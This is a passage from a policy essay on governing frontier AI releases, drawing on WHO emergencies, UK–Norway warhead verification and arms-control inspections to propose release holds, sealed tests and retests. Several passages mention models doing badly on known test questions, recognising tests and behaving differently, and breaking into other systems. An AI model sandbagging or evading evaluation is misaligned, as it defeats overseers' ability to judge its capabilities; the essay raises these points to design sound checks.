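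WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) set out the evidence on the day of the declaration. The Congolese province of Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and two travellers from Congo had tested positive in Uganda's capital. No approved vaccine or treatment existed. WHO issued advice immediately. It corrected its statement the same day because a patient in Kinshasa listed as a confirmed case turned out not to have the virus.

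The committee met two days later and agreed with Tedros. On 22 May he issued three sets of formal recommendations, the longest for the two affected countries, another for their neighbours, and the shortest for all other countries (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). He also asked all governments to report every three months on what they had done.

Tedros acted quickly, but the virus had already been spreading undetected, and fighting in the region has obstructed the response. Congo had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths by 24 November, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). The emergency is still in force. The committee reviewed it again on 17 November, and Tedros extended it the next day, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

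Regional bodies can also declare health emergencies. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) declared a continental emergency over mpox in August 2024, a day before WHO declared a global one. Africa CDC was considering another over Ebola in May 2026, according to IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026). An African or Caribbean body could issue its own warning about an AI model, but could not hold back the model's release in California.

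### Review without consequences

The committee had no power to end the emergency, so the 2026 sequence only resembles after-the-fact review. If its members had disagreed with Tedros on 19 May, he could have kept the declaration in place, just as he went ahead over mpox. The independent panels had even less effect on the decisions they examined, because they reported long after those decisions mattered.

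Their findings also point to a problem with reviewing only declarations. In 2014 and 2020, WHO's mistake was failing to declare an emergency, so there was no declaration to review. A review body for AI would also need to be able to examine a refusal to act.

Some governments have wanted more political control over WHO's emergency decisions. According to a WHO note, several review bodies proposed a council of heads of state to steer pandemic responses. Member states had many questions about the council but broadly supported a smaller standing committee, which WHO's Executive Board set up in 2022. That committee can advise the Director-General but cannot overturn an emergency declaration.

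| Part of the design | At WHO | A possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Notice from a government, or a report from elsewhere | The same, with 48 hours to assess a worrying test result and 24 to report it |
| Decision-maker | The Director-General | The head of an international technical office |
| Expiry | Recommendations lapse after three months unless extended | A hold on release lapses after 14 days unless renewed |
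| Review | Advisory committee, before or soon after a declaration | A panel that examines both declarations and refusals |
| If the review disagrees | The Director-General's decision stands | The panel can end a hold or impose one |

### Declaring an AI emergency

Suppose a developer finds that a model in training can break into well-defended hospital networks without human help, an ability nobody expected for another year. The developer would report this to its government, which would notify the international office. A Kenyan evaluator or a worried employee could also alert the office directly, and the developer's government would then have 24 hours to reply. States without frontier developers could therefore start the process even if a company or its government preferred to wait.

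The head of the office seems the best person to declare an emergency, because a council of 30 governments could easily take a week to meet. At WHO, every member state has one vote in appointing the Director-General, so a country with few outbreaks of its own has as much say as any other. If the AI office copied this rule, Barbados would have an equal vote in choosing the head, though no vote on whether to declare an emergency. WHO's Director-General can serve two terms, but a single term would be sensible for the AI office, because an official who hopes for reappointment has a reason not to upset powerful governments.

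A declaration could have different consequences for different states, as the Ebola recommendations did. The developer's government would require a 14-day hold on release, limit the company's own use of the model to safety work, and check that the model's weights were secure. States with copies of the model in their data centres would secure those copies. Every other state would receive defensive advice, such as which hospital systems to disconnect or watch closely. For a biological capability, the advice would have to be more general.

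The hold would need to be binding, unlike WHO's recommendations. During the West African Ebola epidemic, about a quarter of WHO's members went beyond its advice, with measures such as travel bans. An AI company under commercial pressure might instead do less than advised and release its model. No frontier state has agreed to enforce such a hold. Until one does, a declaration would only be a public request, although OpenAI did pause some of its work on Astra without being ordered to.

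### Where states without frontier developers could sit

These states could have seats on the advisory committee, seats on the review panel, or votes on whether to renew a hold. The advisory committee would be the least useful place for most of them, because its members would have to read secret test results within a day or two and the head of the office could overrule them. One or two experts from these states should still take part, since they might notice if the testers had ignored software used mainly outside rich countries. The states most exposed to the model should also be able to submit their views, as the developer's government would.

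The review panel would have about ten days, enough time for outside experts to examine the evidence in a secure room. It could have nine members, five chosen by states without frontier developers and four by states with them. Overruling the head of the office, whether to impose a hold or end one, could require six votes. The first group of five would then need the support of at least one of the other four to impose a hold, and the four would need at least two of the five to end one.

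All member states could vote on renewal. By then the main question would be whether the remaining risk was acceptable, which governments can judge better from a short summary than from raw test results. The voting rule matters because a hold expires unless members renew it. Under the group majority in the earlier example of a 30-member council, any two of the four frontier states could end a hold by refusing to renew it.

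A compromise would allow one renewal by a simple majority and require a group majority after that. Sixteen of the 30 members could then keep a model off the market for 28 days in all, even if every frontier state objected. Any longer hold would need the support of at least three frontier states. Frontier states might accept this more readily than an open-ended veto, because they would know the longest delay the other members could impose.

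### A later review cannot undo a release

If the head of the office wrongly holds back a model, the review panel can correct the mistake, and the company loses a few weeks of sales. If the head wrongly allows a release, the review may come too late to help. The company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo an attack that someone has already carried out. Once it has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the model either.

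After-the-fact review therefore suits emergency decisions to stop something much better than decisions to allow it. The head of the office should be able to impose a hold alone but not approve a release alone, and the hold should stay in place while the panel is divided. WHO had the opposite default in January 2020. When the committee split, WHO made no declaration, and governments waited another week while the virus spread.

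A hold on release does little to reduce the danger from a model that thieves have already copied, or one that its developer already uses widely inside the company. The notice would have to come at the first worrying test result, before the developer had set a release date.

### Can temporary powers stay temporary?

The polio emergency is the best reason to doubt it. The Director-General declared the emergency on 5 May 2014 and was still extending its temporary recommendations after the committee's 45th meeting in May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. TravelHealthPro's *Polio* page reports a 46th meeting on 30 September. On a plain reading, the limit of two World Health Assemblies should have ended the recommendations in 2015. WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* records that the committee recognised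 concerns about the emergency's length but unanimously supported another extension.

Other health emergencies have ended, including the one for COVID-19 in May 2023. The polio emergency has continued partly because the virus is still spreading and extending non-binding advice puts little burden on governments. A hold on an AI model would burden its developer much more, so the developer would press hard for it to end. But a dangerous capability doesn't fade as an outbreak can. The model would be just as able to attack a hospital on day 15 as on day one, so a cautious council could always find a reason to renew the hold.

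Renewal should therefore depend on whether the safeguards are adequate, and the number of renewals should have a firm limit. WHO has a separate procedure for long-lasting risks, in which the Director-General can issue "standing recommendations" after consulting a different expert committee and must submit them to the next World Health Assembly. Tedros used this procedure for COVID-19 in August 2023, after the emergency had ended. An AI hold could similarly expire after perhaps three months, and the model could then proceed unless governments had adopted a lasting restriction under their ordinary voting rules. Three months is probably too short to agree on a new treaty rule but should be enough to apply an existing threshold.

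### The cost of false alarms

WHO declared an emergency over H1N1 swine flu in April 2009, and the illness turned out to be milder than many had feared. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and later cancelled 50 million. Critics suspected that drug companies had influenced WHO, which had kept the names of its committee members secret. In 2011, a review led by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician, found no evidence of improper influence but criticised the secrecy. An AI office should at least publish the names and interests of its advisers, even if it has to keep their evidence secret.

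Accepting some false alarms can be worth the cost. Suppose a two-week hold costs a developer $50 million, and the incident it might prevent would cause $1 billion in damage. Holds would pay for themselves if one in twenty prevented such an incident. If each hold cost $500 million, one in two would have to. Nobody knows what proportion of AI holds would prevent such an incident, and the proportion would probably change as testing improved.

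This calculation also leaves out the effect on reporting. Governments hid or played down Ebola partly because they expected travel bans, and a developer might avoid running a test that could delay its product. WHO tries to make reporting less damaging by advising against unnecessary restrictions, and in May 2026 it told countries not to close their borders over Ebola. An AI regime could go further and use a levy on all frontier companies to repay part of a developer's losses when a promptly reported alarm proved false. Developers would still need to expect to lose more by concealing a result than by reporting it.

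A lower level of alert would also give the head of the office an option between silence and a full emergency. Reviewers of WHO's response to Ebola recommended an intermediate level. When governments amended the regulations in 2024, however, they rejected a proposed "early action alert" and added a higher level for pandemics instead. For AI, a lower alert could require further tests and warn other governments without stopping a release. If the tests confirmed the danger, the head of the office could still impose a hold.

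## Taking part without learning the secret: the UK–Norway warhead verification work

A panel reviewing a hold on an AI model would need to see the evidence behind it, and that evidence could itself be dangerous. For example, a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to grow a virus shows that the model has a dangerous capability, but it also contains the instructions. Risks that come from true information becoming known are called information hazards. Nuclear powers face the same problem when they consider letting other countries check that they are dismantling warheads. In 2007 Britain and Norway began studying how a country without nuclear weapons could check this without learning how to build one.

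### Sorting the evidence

Some evidence would help an attacker directly. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are mathematical, so defenders have to replace the affected methods, which takes time. Both companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and a description of the weaknesses could help criminals at least until then. But the companies could safely say that the newer American post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses, which helped defenders choose replacements without revealing much about how to break in.

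The contents of a test are also sensitive. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that enforce agreed rules, a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. The model would then seem to be below a threshold it had crossed.

| Who sees it | Biological test | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Threshold, baseline, number of participants, yes or no result | The same, plus which systems to replace |
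| Cleared experts from member states | Scores, uncertainty, disagreements among testers | Scores, types of system at risk, progress on repairs |
| A few testers | Questions, the model's answers, names of pathogens | Questions, working attack code, unrepaired flaws |

Cyber evidence can often move up the table once defenders have fixed the flaw, but a recipe for a virus stays dangerous. The Paris Declaration's promise to publish "non-sensitive findings" would cover only the top row. Someone other than the developer should sort the evidence, because a developer may want to withhold a poor test score that is embarrassing but wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

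### A mock bomb in Norway

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and forbids those countries from seeking such help. If a Norwegian examined a British warhead too closely, both governments could breach the treaty. So for their first exercises the two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and the UK playing the country without nuclear weapons.

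*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes an exercise in which the Norwegians played Torland, an invented nuclear power that had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs. The British played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

The inspectors visited Torland's laboratory in December 2008 to agree on the rules. They returned in June 2009 to follow one bomb through several days of dismantling. Torland used managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that let inspectors check one fact without learning other secrets. The inspectors gave up their phones and watches, and guards escorted them past shrouded equipment. They took notes on numbered pads, which the hosts read before releasing them. The inspectors could use their own computers in a room outside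 the secure area.

The inspectors could not watch the dismantlement itself, so they tracked the bomb's containers. They checked rooms for radiation, then sealed doors and containers with tags that held randomly scattered glitter, and photographed the pattern. If someone replaced a seal, the new pattern would not match the photograph.

The UK and Norway checked what was inside a container with an information barrier, a device that gives a yes or no answer while hiding the measurement. A detector recorded the gamma rays from the container, and the electronics compared them with those of the declared material. A green light meant the material was present, and a red light meant there was none or too little. The device then deleted the data.

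Inspectors will not trust the barrier's light if they think the host has rigged it, and no host will allow a device that might record its secrets. The UK and Norway therefore designed the barrier together, and each built a prototype from ordinary commercial parts. Inspectors could ask the host to swap any part and then examine the one it removed.

### What the inspectors could not confirm

The light was green all four times, and the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process. But they could not confirm that it had been an Odin bomb to begin with. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem". Torland provided papers with serial numbers and dates, but a state that wanted to cheat could forge them.

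Another approach is to compare each warhead with one already known to be genuine. But inspectors still have to confirm that the first warhead is real, because every later measurement depends on it, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) explains.

Other failures were more ordinary. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts' staff, which gave some inspectors a chance to take measurements unsupervised.

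The next exercise, in December 2010, went worse. The Norwegians played the inspectors at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where the hosts had instructions to put security first and not to volunteer information. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were constructed, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals would work. Vague wording also led to misunderstandings about what the building was for. Although nobody had tried to cheat them, the Norwegians left with incomplete information and no suitable inspection plan.

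Afterwards, the two governments recommended asking why each piece of information was secret. A host could reveal some details of a building's security and then change its arrangements to compensate, but it could not do the same with a warhead design. An AI developer could similarly explain how its test facility works without revealing the model's weights.

The governments also came to distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgment based on evidence. Britain and Norway are allies, and their teams grew friendlier during the work, so some of their confidence may have been trust. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes a similar exercise that two nuclear-armed allies, the United States and Britain, ran in 2010 and 2011. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in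 Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, that exercise showed how easily the participants' confidence could break down. Pakistan and the United States would start with much less trust than either pair of allies.

### From two countries to many

Britain and Norway later adapted their barrier to real plutonium. The barrier checks whether the ratio of two forms of the metal is above an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. They tested it in 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and again in 2014, partly to estimate how often it would give a wrong answer. In 2015 they still described it as a research tool. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that counts neutrons only in selected energy ranges, so observers never get the full measurement.

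Twelve states without nuclear weapons attended a workshop in London in 2011. Norway and Britain then joined Sweden and the United States in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which held an exercise called LETTERPRESS at a British air base in 2017, according to NTI, an American non-profit organisation. A larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, worked through the dismantling of a warhead on paper. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that many countries should be able to monitor a dismantling together without spreading secrets, though hard problems remain. None of these groups has yet monitored the dismantling of a real warhead under a treaty.

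Norway's part in the work was more than symbolic. The British said that the Norwegians had challenged long-standing opinions. But Norway had no say over how many warheads Britain kept.

### The chemical weapons inspectorate and NATO

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has to protect secrets while serving 193 member states. Its inspectors routinely visit chemical plants, and a member can also request a challenge inspection of another member. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every member receives the declarations and general reports it needs to be assured that the others are complying. More sensitive material has three levels of classification, and staff see only what their work requires.

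When inspectors analyse a sample at a plant, they can run their software in a "blinded" mode that reports only chemicals on an agreed list, so the plant's other products stay secret. Inspectors already use this information barrier in the field. It avoids much of the initialization problem because the plant's staff normally take the sample at the inspectors' request and in front of them.

Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. That may be long enough for many commercial secrets, but an AI evaluator who had read a working recipe for a virus would need to keep it secret for life.

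NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which dates from 1966, gives allies a larger part in secret policy. Norway and every other ally except France belong to it, and their ministers discuss nuclear plans using classified information. Members without nuclear weapons have also helped write the policy. In the late 1960s, West Germany worked with Britain to draft guidelines on the first use of tactical nuclear weapons. But only the American president can order the use of American nuclear weapons.

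A similar group for AI could let ministers with security clearances help define a cyber threshold while the United States still decided on each model. This arrangement would probably suit Norway, but it would be much harder to extend to Nigeria or Pakistan, which are outside NATO and its security clearance system.

### Joint tests of AI models

Governments have started testing AI models together, though so far mostly on less dangerous subjects. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report on the testing network's third exercise, held in 2025. Institutes from eight countries and the European Commission took part, but the United States did not. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

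The fraud and leak tests checked how two unnamed models behaved as agents in nine languages. Kenya helped to build the test as well as run it, writing 10 of the 79 fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation. But most of the tasks came from public collections, so a developer could have trained a model on them. The institutes were mainly trying to improve their methods, and no decision about a model depended on the results. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

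A smaller trial in 2026 resembled the UK–Norway work more closely. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Singapore's AI Safety Institute and a private group called AVERI tested a Google model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. Britain's institute and Anthropic had rehearsed the method in 2024, but only with a public model and public data, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

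The method relies on an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave, and both sides check the fingerprint before sending anything in. The company then supplies its model and the evaluator supplies its questions. The test runs only after both have approved the code, and the results go to the recipients they have agreed on.

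The trial had weaknesses that would matter in a real dispute. Evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, so the evaluators partly relied on the company they were testing. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was small enough to run on a single chip, whereas the largest models would need many. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review caused more delay than computing did, which could make it hard to finish a test within Astra's 27 days. Governments would need to settle the contracts and approve the software before any emergency.

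The enclave also protected the model and the questions, but it did not protect the public from the answers, which AVERI's staff decrypted and graded. In a biological test, the answers might be the most dangerous part of the evidence.

### A sealed test for an AI threshold

A test for a biological threshold could combine the enclave with an information barrier. Evaluators from Britain, Kenya and Singapore would write the questions together and keep them from the developer. They would run the test inside the developer's facility, on equipment both sides had checked. An automated grader would compare the score with the threshold set by governments and show only whether the score was above or below it. For trials with human novices, the testers could choose a harmless virus that takes about as much skill to produce as a dangerous one, much as the UK–Norway work used cobalt in place of plutonium.

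AI has its own initialization problem, because a company could submit a weaker model than the one it planned to release. The company could be required to publish a fingerprint of the tested model's weights, which inspectors could later compare with the model in use. Any retraining would change the fingerprint and require at least a brief new test. The fingerprint would not reveal whether the company had given the model new tools that made it more dangerous.

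A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, notes that several recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested. A simple pass would not show this, so the barrier could have a second light that comes on when the model's reasoning mentions a test. That light would still miss a model that recognised the test without mentioning it.

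Yes-or-no answers can reveal too much if there are enough of them. Ten answers can distinguish between 1,024 possibilities, and testers who asked about one pathogen after another could end up publishing a list of those the model could explain how to make. Norway and the United Kingdom warned that harmless pieces of information can become sensitive in combination. Governments should therefore agree on a short list of questions before the test and publish one overall result.

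Cleared experts from states without frontier developers would watch the test and see the scores. Norway could probably provide its own, while Barbados might share one with its neighbours. The developer's government would want to vet the experts, but it could use vetting to exclude anyone likely to be awkward. One solution would be to let it reject individuals from a region's list but not leave the region without an expert. The experts would tell their governments the result, how confident they were in it, and whether they had had enough access. The developer could add its comments, as Torland did.

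The full evidence would go into encrypted storage, with a published fingerprint so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. Five custodians in different countries could each hold part of the key, and any three could open the file together. Cyber evidence might become available to all member states 90 days after a repair. Biological evidence might become available only to a second cleared panel, perhaps a year later. If that panel found the first result wrong, it could correct the determination and publish its conclusion without the evidence. This would come too late to stop a release, but testers and developers would know that someone would check their work.

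### Does a sealed result give a state any authority?

A government that sees only a green light may feel that others have asked it to approve a decision it cannot examine. It currently has good reason to be suspicious. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, that when several laboratories disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, outsiders could not verify what had happened.

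The objection seems right about the trial in Singapore. The institute controlled its questions, but it had no power to act on the result, and Google could have declined to take part. The objection is weaker where states have voted on the threshold, helped to write the test and chosen some of the people who run it. The light then shows those states whether a model has passed the threshold they helped to set. Barbados would still have to trust its expert, but governments also rely on experts when nothing is secret.

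The consequences of the result matter just as much. If a red light automatically started a 14-day hold, and a model could not go on sale until the cleared experts had signed their report, states without frontier developers would have some control over the release. The experts could refuse to sign if the host treated them as the British treated the Norwegians in 2010, so a developer that hid too much would delay its own product. If a company could release its model whatever the light showed, the experts could observe the test but not affect the release.

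## Contesting a finding: inspections under the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties

A state that distrusts a test result needs a way to contest it. Three arms control treaties let their members contest each other's conduct, and they differ mainly in what happens if other governments do nothing. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection requested by one member goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, a majority must approve the inspection first. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a complaint goes to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

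### Who has to find the votes

Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That takes 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if at least 11 members don't vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The accused state receives the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive, and it can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. It can also refuse an observer from the accusing state, but the inspectors must record the refusal in their report.

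Under the test-ban treaty, a state that wants an inspection must make the case for it. The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019) says a request must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on technical information gathered by a state, for example by satellite. The accused state has up to 72 hours to explain. The council, which would have 51 members, must decide within 96 hours of the request, and approval takes 30 votes, so any 22 members can block an inspection by not supporting it. Once inspectors are on site, however, the default is to continue. They report within 25 days and carry on unless a majority of the council votes to stop them, but they need a further majority vote to drill or to stay beyond 60 days.

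The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member can ask for a consultative meeting and then take its complaint to the Security Council, where an investigation needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.

| Treaty | What the accuser needs | Effect of an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 11 of 41 council members who do not vote to stop the inspection | Helps the accuser |
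| Nuclear tests | 30 of 51 council members in favour | Helps the accused |
| Biological weapons | 9 of 15 Security Council members in favour, and no permanent member against | Helps the accused |

Many governments would rather not take sides between a powerful state and its accuser, so how a rule treats abstentions may matter more than the size of the majority it requires. If Barbados accused the United States of letting a dangerous model through, its Caribbean neighbours might well abstain. Their abstentions would help Barbados under the chemical weapons rule and the United States under the other two.

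### Russia's complaint about biological laboratories

In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention in Ukrainian laboratories. A consultative meeting in September ended without consensus on whether the allegations had merit, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022). Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission of all 15 Council members. It would have been the first investigation of its kind with a Council mandate, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022).

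When the Council voted on 2 November, only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022). The proposal was seven votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain in some votes, but Council members have seldom applied this rule, and both Russia and the United States voted.

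Several members that abstained explained why. Norway said that Russia's documents were mostly its own assertions, and objected that Russia, the complainant, had also drafted the resolution. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence strong enough to need an answer. The United Arab Emirates pointed out that members had never agreed on what should trigger an investigation or how to run one. Mexico doubted that a commission could report within the 28 days Russia's draft allowed.

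Under the chemical weapons rule, the same votes would have let the inspection go ahead, because three members out of 15 is only a fifth, far short of the three-quarters needed to stop it. Some of the ten members that abstained might have voted no if abstaining would have let the inspection proceed, but stopping it would have taken nine of them. The Security Council's rule blocked a complaint that most members thought weak, but it would just as easily block a strong complaint against any permanent member, including the United States or China.

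### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

The chemical weapons rule strongly favours accusers, but no member had ever used it by 2021, according to Masterson's *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* (2021), and none appears to have used it since.

Syria was the obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. It joined the convention in 2013, and new reports of chemical attacks followed in 2014. The inspectorate responded with a fact-finding mission and a team to check Syria's declarations, both arranged with the Syrian government's consent. A history by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), suggests that members thought a formal challenge was too politically risky and feared that a botched inspection would discredit the procedure. But because the teams could do only what Syria, and later Russia, would support, they were open to accusations of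 bias.

In 2013 the Executive Council gave members an even stronger power. It told the inspectorate to visit any further site that a member identified as part of Syria's weapons programme. The head of the inspectorate could decide that a visit was unwarranted, but the Council could not stop one. UNIDIR records that no member used this power either.

A defender of challenge inspections could reply that they deter violations. A government that knows inspectors could arrive at 12 hours' notice may decide not to build a secret factory, and nobody would hear about that decision. The right to request an inspection may also make states answer private questions more seriously. That claim is hard to disprove because the inspectorate publishes very little about these consultations.

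But the right did not deter Syria. International investigators later held its government responsible for sarin attacks in 2017, more than three years after it joined the chemical weapons treaty. Masterson suggests that the lack of any precedent may have encouraged Syria to think it could keep and use weapons without much risk. She proposes holding practice inspections every year and starting to use the real ones. This evidence seems to favor the view that the procedure is too risky to invoke. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and it risks retaliation. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state has moved the evidence, that state can claim it has been cleared.

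Practice makes inspections less likely to go wrong. In October and November 2026, the test-ban organisation held a mock inspection in Namibia with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, puts the search area at about 900 square kilometres. Signatory states nominated the people who played the inspectors. Governments could hold similar exercises for AI without waiting for a treaty. An evaluator from Nairobi, for example, could use a harmless model to learn how to question a developer's results.

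### When distant evidence is not enough

A state that cannot send inspectors may be unable to establish whether a suspected violation took place, as a dispute over China shows. In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test in June 2020 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The test-ban organisation, CTBTO (2026), replied that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500 tonnes of explosive power that its network can reliably identify, so the data were not enough to determine their cause.

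JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) explains that inspectors could have looked for evidence near the epicentre, but nobody can request an inspection until the test-ban treaty enters into force. In February 2026 the treaty still lacked nine of the 44 ratifications it requires. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China are among the states that refuse to ratify it.

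The monitoring network helps weaker states even without inspections. During the negotiations, some governments wanted to exclude evidence that states had gathered themselves, because they expected it to favour the states with the best equipment (FAS, *Article IV*). They lost, but the treaty also gives every member equal access to the network's data. Namibia hosts two of the network's facilities. States without frontier developers would benefit from a similar shared record of AI incident reports and published test results. Otherwise the United States, whose intelligence agencies already see some unreleased models, would have far more evidence for a complaint than Kenya would.

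### Complaints from affected people

Complaints can also come from people outside government. The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993, after criticism of its support for a dam on India's Narmada river. Two or more people with a common interest can complain if they live in the area of a project and believe that the Bank has harmed them, or is likely to, by breaking its own policies. They must first raise the problem with the Bank's staff. A local organisation can represent them, or a foreign one in exceptional cases. The panel's three members recommend whether to investigate, and the Bank's board decides. The panel can report that the Bank broke its rules but cannot order a remedy.

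In 2004, shopkeepers in Mumbai complained to the World Bank's Inspection Panel about a transport project that would move them from busy roads to sites where they expected to lose customers. The panel reported in December 2005 that the Bank had not followed its resettlement policies. In March 2006 the Bank suspended payments for the road and resettlement parts of the project. It resumed them in June, after the state government had met conditions for better treatment of the people being moved. The process took about two years, and it worked largely because the Bank could stop paying.

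A similar right could reduce the diplomatic risk of complaining about an AI model. The government of Barbados might hesitate to accuse an American company during trade talks with Washington. Two hospitals in Bridgetown that use the software at risk would have less reason to hesitate, and the government could truthfully say the complaint wasn't its own.

### Two kinds of AI complaint

A state might complain that a threshold is too high, or that testers were wrong to find a model below it. The first complaint is mostly about acceptable risk, so inspecting a model would not settle it. The council that sets thresholds should have to answer it with reasons, perhaps within 60 days, and hold a vote if enough members ask for one. This kind of complaint should not delay the release of any model. If it did, a state that had lost the vote on a threshold could reopen the argument every time a company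 finished a model.

The second complaint needs a new test. The people who run the test would answer one factual question and leave others to decide the consequences, as the Espoo Convention's inquiry commission does.

Any member state, or two or more organisations that the model could harm, should be able to make this second complaint. Company employees could send evidence in confidence to the international technical office, which could then complain in its own name. The office should also retest some models chosen at random. If it retested one model in five this way, a retest would look much less like an accusation, and complainants might be less reluctant to request one than states have been to request challenge inspections.

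**Standard of evidence.** Ghana's "compelling prima facie case" would be too high a standard, because the developer holds most of the evidence. A complainant should only have to give a credible reason for doubt. For example, users might have got an earlier version of the model to do something the testers said the new one could not do, or the published report might show that testers made very few attempts. A rumour in a newspaper would not be enough. Three experts, drawn by lot from a standing list, could decide within 72 hours whether the complaint met this standard.

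The developer would then have to show that the model was below the threshold, as OpenAI has sometimes required of itself.

The council could stop the retest within two days by a three-quarters majority. On the 30-member council in the earlier example, that would take 23 votes. The four frontier states would need 19 allies to reach that number, and any eight members could keep the retest going by not voting to stop it. If the retest instead needed approval from about the same share of members as a test-ban inspection, it would take 18 votes, and the frontier states could block it with nine allies.

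### Should the release wait?

A retest that finishes after the release may come too late, but a company would object strongly if any complaint could stop a release. If OpenAI had made a firm finding that Astra was below the threshold, other states would have had only two days before the release to read the report, find a flaw and write a complaint.

A developer should therefore wait seven days between publishing a finding and releasing the model. If the experts accepted a complaint made in that time, the release would wait up to 14 days for the retest. A complaint on the last day would delay the release by at most 19 days: three for the experts, two for the council and 14 for the retest. Any extension would need a majority of the council. A developer in a hurry could ask for an independent retest before publishing its finding.

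A model already on sale should normally stay available during a retest, because people may depend on it. If the evidence pointed to immediate danger, the head of the technical office could use the separate emergency power to restrict it.

If the retest were inconclusive, as the seismic data were in 2020, the developer could release the model with the safeguards required above the threshold. But if the retest was inconclusive because the developer had limited the testers' access, the developer should lift those limits before releasing the model.

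### Who retests, and what they examine

Neither the original testers nor the complainant should run the retest. The office could draw two institutes by lot from an approved list, excluding any from the developer's country or the complainant's. At least one should come from a state without frontier developers, even if it has to borrow some of its staff. As under the chemical weapons treaty, the complainant could send an observer, and the testers would record any refusal to admit one.

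The office would first order the developer to preserve the model and its records. Twelve hours' notice may be reasonable for a chemical plant, where removing every trace of a substance in that time is difficult, but a company can delete or alter a digital log in seconds. Developers should therefore have to deposit an encrypted copy of their test logs with the office before they publish any finding.

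| What inspectors examine | What they would look for |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Whether the company tested the version it plans to release |
| Test settings | Whether safeguards were on, which tools the model had, and how long it could work |
| The full list of test runs | Whether the company left out runs that went badly for it |
| Individual answers and scores | Whether graders marked dangerous answers as failures |
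| Training records | Whether the model had already seen the test questions, or had learned to do badly on them |
| Records of human trials | Who took part, who dropped out, and what help they had |

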